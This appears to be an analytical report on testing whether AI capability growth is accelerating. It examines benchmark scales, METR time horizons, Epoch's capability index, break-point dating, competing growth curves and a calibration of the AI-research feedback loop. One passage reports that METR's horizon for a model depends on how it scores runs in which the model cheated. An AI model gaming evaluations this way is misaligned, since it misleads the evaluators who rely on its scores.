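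A wider class of changes preserves finite-time blow-up. If an increasing transformation gives finite results for finite values and grows without limit, the old and new series become infinite on the same date. Taking the logarithm of a growing series meets these conditions, but converting capability into a percentage score does not. On the earlier path with p = 1.5, capability becomes infinite after 24 months. Ho and colleagues' formula, with C = log I, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, gives a benchmark score of I/(1 + I). At six-month intervals, this score is 50, 64, 80, 94 and finally 100 per cent. The last gain is only 6 points, so a chart of the scores would show progress levelling off as capability became infinite.

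### Jafari and colleagues' tests

Jafari and colleagues promise tests of runaway growth that anyone could run on public or internal records of benchmarks, power and bandwidth. They define capability using losses on a fixed set of tasks. For each task, they divide the current loss by the lowest achievable loss and take the logarithm, then compute a weighted average across tasks. Capability is the fall in this average since a reference date, so it is zero on that date.

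According to the paper's Proposition 1, changing the scale from I to aI + b, with a above 0, does not affect whether capability blows up. This is correct, since adding or multiplying by a finite number cannot make an infinite quantity finite. Its conclusion is that the exponent p, and the tests based on it, do not depend on the benchmark weights or on any increasing rescaling of the individual losses. That doesn't follow, and it is false. If capability grows exponentially on one task and linearly on another, putting all the weight on the first gives p = 1 and putting it all on the second gives p = 0.

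The choice of reference date causes the same problem, because moving it adds a constant to every value. Suppose capability is 0.3 and rising by 0.4 a year, and that yearly rise is itself growing by 0.2 a year. Then p = 0.3 × 0.2/0.4² = 0.375. An earlier reference date that makes today's capability 1.1 raises p to 1.375, although the losses and their trend are unchanged. For any series that is speeding up, a large enough constant pushes p above 1. On the reference date, I is zero, so log I is undefined. Shortly afterwards, p is close to 0 however sharply a smooth series is curving upwards. The problem fades if capability grows without limit, because b/I then tends to zero.

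On this scale, however, capability has an upper limit, because losses cannot fall below the lowest achievable level. If the average loss (a geometric mean) is four times its floor on the reference date, capability can never exceed log 4, or about 1.39. Infinite capability is therefore impossible by definition, whatever AI systems can do, which leaves only the paper's second kind of singularity, in which capability approaches a finite threshold at unlimited speed. Taking the logarithm of each loss's distance above its floor would remove the limit.

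Jafari and colleagues are more careful in their proposed tests than in Proposition 1. In the rolling-slope test, a researcher takes the observations around a date, calculates I′ from the differences between them and estimates p by fitting a line to log I′ against log I. At the usual 5 per cent level, the researcher concludes that p exceeds 1 only if the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above 1. Jafari and colleagues also allow for correlated errors, propose smoothing the noisy series, and require separate estimates before and after any break in trend. They want results from two sets of benchmarks with no tasks in common, which would reveal the dependence on benchmarks that Proposition 1 rules out.

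This test could work with a proxy that has a natural zero, such as efficiency, if the data were good enough. But log I′ is defined only while capability is rising. If no new model beats the record for a few months, the researcher has to drop those months or smooth over them, and either choice affects the slope.

The envelope test looks for physical limits that would rule out a singularity. It uses the inequality

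I′ ≤ Φ(I)·φ(t)

The factor φ is the highest rate at which a facility could produce improvement. It is set by the tightest of the limits imposed by the facility's power and temperature, its memory bandwidth, and its input and output bandwidth. Φ describes how the attainable speed depends on capability, and the researcher estimates it by regressing I′/φ on I. As with Ord's integral, capability cannot become infinite in finite time if φ stays finite and the integral of 1/Φ is infinite.

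The logic of these tests is sound, but the inputs are weak. To calculate φ, a researcher needs the largest possible gain in capability per bit processed. The paper gives no value for this gain, which better algorithms could also raise. Φ is supposed to be an upper limit, but an ordinary regression runs through the middle of the data, so some observations will lie above the estimate. The integral also depends on Φ at levels of capability far beyond any measurement, the same obstacle Ord found for tests of a singularity. The paper describes these tests as falsifiable but does not apply them to any actual series.

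### Changes in the instrument

Even with a well-chosen scale, a series can change because the measuring procedure has changed. In March 2026 METR corrected its time-horizon calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20 per cent reduction equals about 1.3 months of progress. A researcher who joined uncorrected older values to corrected newer ones would mistake the correction for a slowdown in progress.

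Scoring rules can have a far larger effect. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, the 50 per cent horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at the same pace. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In a test of acceleration, it is better to record such a model as beyond the range the tasks can measure than as a precise point.

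Benchmark makers also correct their questions. Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Its hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Scores from the two versions should be combined in one series only if some models have been tested on both. Uncorrected errors create a false ceiling. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every problem correctly scores only 90 per cent.

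A model's score also depends on its harness, the program that passes it tasks and manages its memory. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of interactive puzzles, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize treats only the first figure as comparable across models. A chart that switched harnesses between two models would show a leap even if the models were equally good.

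Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, which raises scores without a matching gain in skill. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. To look for these effects, Ho and colleagues compared 9 recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with 10 on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result is not statistically significant. The comparison would also miss any contamination that affected both groups equally.

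ECI inherits these problems from its benchmarks. New data can also change its estimates for old models, so a researcher should save a dated copy of the whole index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, uses a frozen copy from April 2026 and repeats its analysis with an index from the company Artificial Analysis. That index covers only 55 per cent of the papers, but the two main effects the audit reports for it have the same direction as with ECI. Agreement between ECI and the time horizon is weaker support than it may seem, because both rely heavily on tasks that are easy to score automatically.

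### Narrow research skill and broad capability

The feedback loop requires only that AI systems be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Narrow capability could accelerate alone, for example if AI systems became excellent at tasks with quickly checkable results but improved slowly at work that needs scarce data or human judgement.

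In the model, algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself when its total feedback elasticity exceeds 1. For broad capability to accelerate too, the sum of this elasticity and a second term must exceed 1. The second term measures how the effect of efficiency on broad capability changes as efficiency rises. If the total elasticity is 1.2 and the second term is −0.3, the sum is 0.9, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates while the growth of broad capability slows down.

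A broad index could miss the start of such a process. If the benchmarks relevant to AI research are a small part of ECI, even a sharp improvement on them might barely change the total. An index of research skill would show the improvement sooner. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts Epoch AI's method to research and development tasks in computer science, comparing each AI agent's result with a human reference solution. Its scale sets one model, Kimi K2.7, to 0, so the logarithm of the index is undefined for that model and for any weaker one. A researcher would have to convert the scores to an exponential scale before estimating p.

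A narrow index can mislead in the other direction if it covers only part of the research process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary computing steps whose costs are added together. If each accounts for half the total cost and AI makes the second step ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55 per cent of its original level, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Even unlimited improvement in the second step could at most double overall efficiency. A benchmark for that step alone would show a large acceleration, while progress in training as a whole sped up briefly and then slowed.

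Research skill and algorithmic efficiency are the better proxies for testing a claim that AI research is speeding itself up. Several of the feared dangers of rapid progress depend on other abilities, such as designing a virus or attacking computer networks, so testing claims about them also requires measuring those abilities.

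## Choosing the time window and the curve

After choosing a data series and a scale, a researcher must decide which dates to include and what kind of curve to fit. Either decision can make an acceleration appear or disappear.

### One series, three growth rates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time of the 50 per cent time horizon for three windows, using both its old task set and its newly revised one. The last two columns, calculated from the new figures, show the growth per year and the month in which the horizon would reach 167 hours (a month of full-time work), starting from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

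| Window | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year | Horizon of one working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

Estimated doubling times are shorter for recent years with both sets of tasks, and more data have not removed the difference. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses a later METR file with 26 models, reports a doubling time of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

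The best window to use depends on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. If that is right, the short window reflects a temporary boost. But the doubling times are also consistent with AI systems having begun to speed up AI research, in which case even the short window may give too slow a pace.

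Three published points are enough to show how fragile such comparisons are. GPT-4 (released 14 March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025) has one of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) has one of 320 minutes. The 713 days between the first two releases contain log₂(60/3.5) = 4.10 doublings, or one every 174 days. The next 273 days contain log₂(320/60) = 2.42 doublings, or one every 113 days. Growth seems to have become about 1.5 times as fast.

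If the middle point is OpenAI's o3 instead, the acceleration becomes a slight slowdown, even though the first and last points are the same. o3 came out on 16 April 2025, seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and has a horizon of 121 minutes. The doubling time is 149 days from GPT-4 to o3 and 158 days from o3 to Opus 4.5.

Measurement error could also produce the difference in doubling time between the two time intervals. If the true horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 92 minutes, which is within METR's 95 per cent confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes, the doubling time would be 151 days in both.

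The start date of the window affects the measured doubling time as much as the middle does. METR gives a time horizon of 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, hardly more than for the March version. The average doubling time up to Opus 4.5 is 151 days when measured from March 2023 but 116 days when measured from November, because the later start leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely moved.

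### Dating a break

An analyst who picks the start of a "new trend" after looking at the chart will tend to overstate the change. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months throughout and is measured seven times, half a year apart. By chance, the middle reading comes out about 30 per cent too low, which is half a doubling. The data then show 2.5 doublings in the first 18 months, or one every 7.2 months, and 3.5 in the next 18, or one every 5.1 months. Growth appears to have sped up by 40 per cent at the middle reading, although the true rate was constant.

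Someone looking for a break will choose a low reading like this one, because the line rises most steeply from there. The intervals METR reports for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 correspond to standard errors of around half a doubling. If the errors are independent, the lowest of five readings will on average be 1.16 standard errors too low, so the error in the example is not unusual. In practice METR's errors are partly shared, since a task set that is too easy raises every model's horizon, and shared errors distort a slope less.

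Searching for the date of a break also makes false alarms more likely. When there is no break, testing a single date fixed in advance at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. If a search over many dates amounts to five independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in the ECI to 8 April 2024. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it.

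A broken line always fits at least as well as a single line, so Epoch AI compared them with scores that penalise extra parameters. On the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, the single line scored 48.8 and the broken line 43.6, which makes the broken line about 13 times as well supported. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line scored better on this criterion in 90 per cent of the samples and on a stricter one in about 80 per cent.

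These figures favour a change of pace, though less strongly than they seem to. The criterion counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, but a free choice among 5,000 dates gives the model more room to fit noise than one ordinary parameter would. The date is also uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and the ratio of the two slopes could be anything from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI also notes that it did not try a smooth exponential. If the pace had been rising gradually all along, the method would still have returned a break somewhere in the middle.

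Analysts disagree about when the trend in METR's series changed. Epoch AI dates a 40 per cent acceleration to October 2024. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, reads a faster trend off the chart starting sometime in 2024 and mentions reasoning models as a possible cause. These models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview on 12 September 2024. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, reports a break around February or March 2024 and objects that this is months too early for reasoning models to have caused it.

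Part of this puzzle may come from requiring the two lines to meet. A newer analysis by Epoch AI, using the index as it stood on 1 September 2026, fits separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and the others 6. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, so the new models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope. Connected lines can't show a jump, so the steeper one has to start earlier to reach the right height. Extended backwards, Epoch AI's two lines cross in early February 2024. Fitting connected lines would therefore place the break seven months before the first reasoning models even if those models had caused the whole change. This does not answer the LessWrong post's second objection, that several models without such reasoning also lie on the faster trend.

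Splitting by type of model avoids the search for a date, but it still relies on hindsight, because nobody would have proposed this split in 2022. Epoch AI also counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so from then on the split by type is a split by date.

Progress on this index sped up and then, as far as these points can show, held a steady pace. The record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the yearly gain to keep rising, so the change of slope does not by itself suggest it.

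In METR's series, equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not reflect equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steady improvement would therefore look like acceleration as horizons passed through that range. The leading models passed through it mostly in 2024, which is where people see the break. This cannot fully explain the break, because the rise from 60 to 320 minutes in 2025 was also fast and lies above that range.

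### Four curves through the same points

The usual candidates are an exponential, a logistic curve (an S-curve that starts almost exponential and flattens below a ceiling), a hyperbola and a piecewise curve whose growth rate changes at some date. The following versions all equal 1 today and are currently growing at a rate equivalent to doubling every four months.

| Curve | 12 months ago | 4 months ago | Today | In 4 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
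|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 64 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 16 |
| Hyperbola | 0.32 | 0.59 | 1 | 3.3 | infinite after 5.8 months | – |
| Piecewise: 8-month doublings until 4 months ago | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 64 |

The hyperbola and the piecewise curve differ from the exponential in the past, so old data can count against them. The logistic curve has almost the same past as the exponential and a completely different future. To see why, write E for the exponential that the logistic curve h follows at the start, and K for the ceiling. Then

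h = E/(1 + E/K), and therefore h/E = 1 − h/K

A logistic curve at 5 per cent of its ceiling is exactly 5 per cent below the matching exponential. The gap grows to 20 per cent at 20 per cent of the ceiling, and to 50 per cent at the halfway point.

METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or from 47 per cent below the estimate to 128 per cent above it, which is too wide to reveal a gap of 5 per cent. Even if the exponential were known perfectly, a single reading this uncertain could not reveal the slowdown until the curve was close to half its ceiling. Going from 5 per cent to 50 per cent of the ceiling takes 4.2 doublings of the underlying exponential, or about 18 months at 131 days per doubling. Several models together would reveal the slowdown sooner, but there would still be no sign of it for most of the run-up to a plateau.

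The hyperbola has a different weakness, which is that it is extremely sensitive to small errors. *Think Fast* (2026) measures time horizons for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential explains 87 per cent of the variation in the data, a hyperbola 82 and a straight line 46. When the researchers resampled the data, the hyperbola's singularity date varied widely, and they chose the exponential partly because it was stable and gave a doubling time that is easy to report. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a summary, but they aren't evidence that growth is exponential, and the difference between 87 and 82 per cent is only weak evidence for it.

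Hyperbolic growth in the time horizon wouldn't necessarily mean an intelligence explosion either. An AI system that could do every task a skilled person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition, even though its ability was finite. The horizon could therefore rise towards infinity because people had run out of longer tasks to compare the system on.

### A plateau that later models broke through

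Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the same METR data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the old-task horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025). The curve's inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling and its rise in minutes per day begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve in its original study and, according to Ge and colleagues, had found an inflection point far in the future.

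The logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, so it typically misses by about 5 minutes, while METR's exponential has a mean squared error of 340 and typically misses by about 18 minutes. The comparison is biased towards the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10 per cent error on a model with a horizon of nearly three hours outweighs a hundredfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. The logistic fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. The logistic curve also has three free parameters to the exponential's two, and both errors come from the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say that they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

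They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model the horizon is a product,

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

where b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of the reasoning training added to it, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. If b and r each follow an S-curve, the inflection points fall on 21 November 2024 for the base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account base models were already running out of steam, reasoning took over, and without another breakthrough of the same size progress will stall. The projection stays close to METR's long-run trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

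An accompanying theorem treats a simplified version of the model, a product of k S-curves that reach their inflection points one after another. At first all the curves grow exponentially, so the product grows k times as fast as one of them. Each curve stops contributing to growth when it saturates, so with three curves the growth rate falls from three times that of a single curve to two, then one, then zero. Because its growth can only slow, this version cannot reproduce the faster growth since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce it because the reasoning term enters partway through. Its forecast therefore depends on how many more such terms will enter, a question Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the field.

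Later models allow a direct check on the single S-curve. Ge and colleagues do not state its ceiling, but it can be estimated roughly from the inflection date in early June 2025, when the curve is at half that height. On the old tasks, METR gives 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes at the inflection, which puts the ceiling at about 200.

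Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data set. Its horizon on the old tasks is 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268, so it did not yet refute a ceiling of 200 minutes. The next models did refute it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is more than three and a half times the ceiling. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, nearly five times the ceiling, although METR's tasks no longer give a precise value at that length. The change of tasks cannot explain the gap, because it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent, and a ceiling 55 per cent higher would still be only about five hours.

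The second model is harder to judge. It tracked METR's long-run trend, and seven-month doublings from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lead to only about six hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 had passed that five months earlier, so both projections were too low. Yet a defender could raise the ceiling and move the inflection date, just as a believer in a singularity can recalculate the date after it has passed. The particular curve with a ceiling of about three hours has failed, but the data don't refute the general claim that growth will level off, which was never in much doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve. It would be more useful to know how high the curve will go before it levels off, but we can't determine that from its early part. The later version of the paper by Ge and colleagues nevertheless has a firmer title, *Position: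 AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### The population hyperbola

The forecast that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made in 1960 shows the opposite mistake, an acceleration that people expected to continue. As Li and colleagues recall, the fitted curve had the form

N = C/(T − t)

where N is the world's population, C a constant and T the date 13 November 2026. On this curve population grows at the rate 1/(T − t), which was 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 and doubles each time the remaining time halves. The table compares the curve, scaled to match the population of 1960, with rounded United Nations estimates. The growth rates are averages since the previous row.

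| Year | Hyperbola, billions | Actual, billions | Growth on the hyperbola, per cent a year | Actual growth, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1975 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1990 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 1.2 |

For 15 years, world population exceeded the hyperbolic curve forecast in 1960, and in 1990 it was still within a few per cent of it. Anyone who compared only the totals would have called the forecast a success. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen, while the curve required it to keep rising. Population was far enough ahead of the curve that the slower growth did not erase its lead until the second half of the 1980s. Tests of a claim about acceleration should therefore use growth rates, which are noisier than levels but react sooner.

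Population left the curve because families became smaller. In the 1960s women had about five children on average, and today they have fewer than two and a half. The economist Michael Kremer later explained the long acceleration as a feedback loop: more people produced more ideas, better technology fed more people, and so population grew faster. The loop depended on people having more children as they got more food and wealth. When that stopped, the acceleration ended, long before the world ran out of food or space.

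Although the early figures are rough, two thousand years of population data that follow a hyperbola still support the claim that growth had been speeding up and that no single exponential describes it. But they could not show that the feedback would survive conditions that had never occurred before, such as widespread education and reliable contraception. For AI, the corresponding worry is that a link in the research loop will strengthen or weaken once AI systems do most of the research.

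### Letting later data choose

The simplest way to avoid picking a window that favors a particular result is to fix it before looking at the data. A start date can come from a rule, such as "the first model that METR could measure on the new tasks", or from an outside event. If several windows are reasonable, the researcher should report results for all of them, as METR did. An acceleration that appears in every reasonable window is more credible than one that appears only when the window starts in a particular month.

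The best available way to choose between curves is to fit each one to the earlier part of the record and score it on the later part. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for eight curves, including a straight line, a line with one break, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola. Its four series were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For the time horizon, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024, predicted the later ones and measured the errors. It then repeated this to the end of the series, adding one model to the fitting data each time. It had chosen in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after each fitting period.

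On three of the four series, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that benchmark, and Epoch AI suggests developers have not trained for such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to show much of a break in the trend.

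Epoch AI checked whether these results depended on how it had prepared the data. More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so in one version it filled in daily values between record-setting models. The main conclusions held in all four versions. It also dropped single observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, and on each series several other upward-bending curves stayed close to the best-fitting one. The report is good evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics has been faster than a single straight line since 2023 would suggest. It does not show whether progress sped up once or keeps speeding up, and only the second would suggest self-sustaining acceleration.

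Hindsight can still affect tests on held-out data. The procedure fits each curve's parameters without the later points, but the people who chose the curves had seen the whole record, and the winning split depends on something they learned from it. Only data from after publication avoid this problem.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, fits METR's trend to models from before such agents spread and checks it against later ones. It follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. This keeps out unreliable values but biases the later trend downwards, because it removes the models that did best. Recording those models' horizons as "at least 16 hours" avoids that bias.

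Opus 4.6 provided a small test of METR's three windows. Anthropic released it a week after METR published its table on 29 January 2026, and 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, the trend since 2019 predicts 6.9 hours for Opus 4.6, the trend since 2023 predicts 7.9 and the trend since 2024, the fastest, predicts 9.4. The reported value of about 12 hours is closest to the last of these. But it is only 0.8 doublings above the lowest prediction, and the measurements for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each have an error of about half a doubling, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

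After a full year, the slowest and fastest predictions would differ by 2.3 doublings, enough to distinguish them with measurements of this quality. But the predictions would then be 19 and 93 hours, neither of which METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

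## Estimating the strength of the feedback from public figures

A curve fitted to capability scores cannot show how much of the growth comes from AI systems improving their successors. A more direct method is to estimate each link of the feedback loop separately and multiply the results. Cunningham and colleagues did this with public figures in September 2026 and found that the feedback is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation is short enough to redo by hand, and its result depends mainly on how fast algorithms are improving and how much AI helps researchers.

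### The calibration step by step

The starting point is the Jones model, dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ, where E now covers all research effort, including the chips used for experiments. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency A leads to x per cent more research effort. The total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is then 1 − β + λx, and growth accelerates by itself if this exceeds 1, or in other words if (λ/β)·x exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues split x into two parts, with the ECI as the measure of capability, which gives the condition

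r·u·w > 1

- r is the return to research, λ/β.
- u is the rise in research effort per ECI point.
- w is the number of ECI points gained when A rises by a factor of e (about 2.72) and training compute stays the same.

The ECI's arbitrary unit does no harm here, because stretching the scale raises w and lowers u by the same factor.

They estimate r from two growth rates, g_A for algorithmic efficiency and g_E for research effort. In the Jones model, g_A changes at the proportional rate λg_E − βg_A. If algorithmic progress has been steady, this rate is zero, so g_A/g_E equals λ/β.

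Cunningham and colleagues take g_A from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. That makes g_A equal to ln 3, or about 1.10. g_E is the average growth rate of the research inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. Staff has grown two- to threefold a year and AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues treat both as threefold, so g_E is ln 3 whatever the spending shares, which are unknown. This gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. With the unrounded figures, r could be as low as 0.92 (if only chips mattered) or as high as 1.58 (if only staff mattered and it doubled each year).

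Plotting ECI against the natural logarithm of training compute for many models gives a slope of about 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so they use 6.5 for w. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then adds about 4.5 ECI points.

With these values the condition becomes u > 1/6.5 = 0.154, or about 15 per cent more research effort per ECI point as a logarithmic rate (17 per cent as an ordinary percentage). The other values of u below are also logarithmic rates. Gaining one ECI point takes algorithms that are 17 per cent more efficient, so each point must raise research effort by at least as much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research effort by at least 17 per cent.

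There is almost no public evidence on u itself. Cunningham and colleagues make do with a survey in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, in which staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. They assume that the benefit was roughly nil in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, which gives

u = ln 4/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent

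The product r·u·w is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach 1, the 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also covers only human work, which is one part of research effort. If human work has a weight of one third and experiments two thirds, a fourfold gain in human productivity raises total effort by a factor of only 1.6, and u falls to 3 per cent. The figures also do not quite match in time, since the survey concerned Mythos Preview and the 16 points run to Opus 4.8. This matters less, because u would be 10 per cent with 14 points and 8 per cent with 18.

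The paper also describes a way to estimate u without surveys. It models the effective number of AI researchers as K·C^γ, where K is the compute that runs them, C is exp(ECI) and γ measures how much a more capable system is worth compared with more copies. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, u equals γ times the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. Work from 2023 implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. If γ is 0.3, u reaches the threshold when that share is 51 per cent. If γ is 0.15, u falls just short even when the share is 100 per cent. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. This is only weak support for their verdict, because the values of γ combine two separate studies of older models on different tasks.

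The doubtful step in the model of full automation is Chan and colleagues' assumption that research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency. Under the same formula, if all research effort comes from AI researchers, this assumption requires γ·w = 1, so γ would have to be 0.154, near the bottom of the range. With a γ of 0.3, each doubling of efficiency would almost quadruple research labour.

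### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

Cunningham and colleagues list several alternatives to the estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, but do not run them through the calibration. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that progress in pre-training (the phase in which a model learns to predict text) is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold for all stages of training together. Cunningham and colleagues take the highest figure, tenfold for all stages, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 post in a newsletter for what Epoch AI calls more opinionated or informal takes.

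The table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year and changes only the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Scope of the estimate | Return to research r | Threshold for u with w = 6.5 | Threshold for u with w fitted to the ECI trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training, small models | 0.37 | 42% | 32% |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training, largest models | 0.83 | 18% | 18% |
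| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | Pre-training | 1.00 | 15% | 17% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.14 | 13.5% | 15% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.10 | 7% | 12% |

With w at 6.5, the estimate of 9 per cent for u is below every threshold except the last, which assumes that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, the same survey and ECI scores imply that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. The sixfold estimate that Ho and colleagues derived from benchmark scores gives a threshold of 9.4 per cent, which is too close to 9 per cent to show whether the acceleration has begun.

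But the tenfold figure does not fit well with the other inputs. If w is 6.5, tenfold algorithmic progress adds 6.5 × ln 10 = 15 ECI points a year, which is all of the index's recent growth. Training compute has also grown about fourfold a year, which should have added another 9 points. Threefold progress fits much better, since it adds 7 points, which makes a total of 16 with the 9 from compute.

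The last column of the table corrects for this by choosing w so that algorithms and compute together produce 15 points a year. All the thresholds are then above 9 per cent. The conclusion would change only if algorithms accounted for more than 12.7 of the 15 points. This correction is uncertain, because few companies have disclosed the training compute of their models since 2024. It also assumes that research effort triples each year. If effort only doubled each year, 8 of the 15 points would be enough to change the conclusion.

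Replacing only one growth rate has other problems. Estimates for pre-training leave out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which have contributed much of the recent progress. The estimates also cover different years. The threefold figure comes from a study from 2024, when AI systems did little research, whereas a tenfold pace in 2026 would partly reflect larger research budgets and AI labour. If effort has grown faster too, r is lower than the table suggests. With tenfold progress and w at 6.5, effort growth of about 3.7-fold a year would restore the original conclusion, and chips alone have grown 3.3-fold.

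### Assumptions that carry the result

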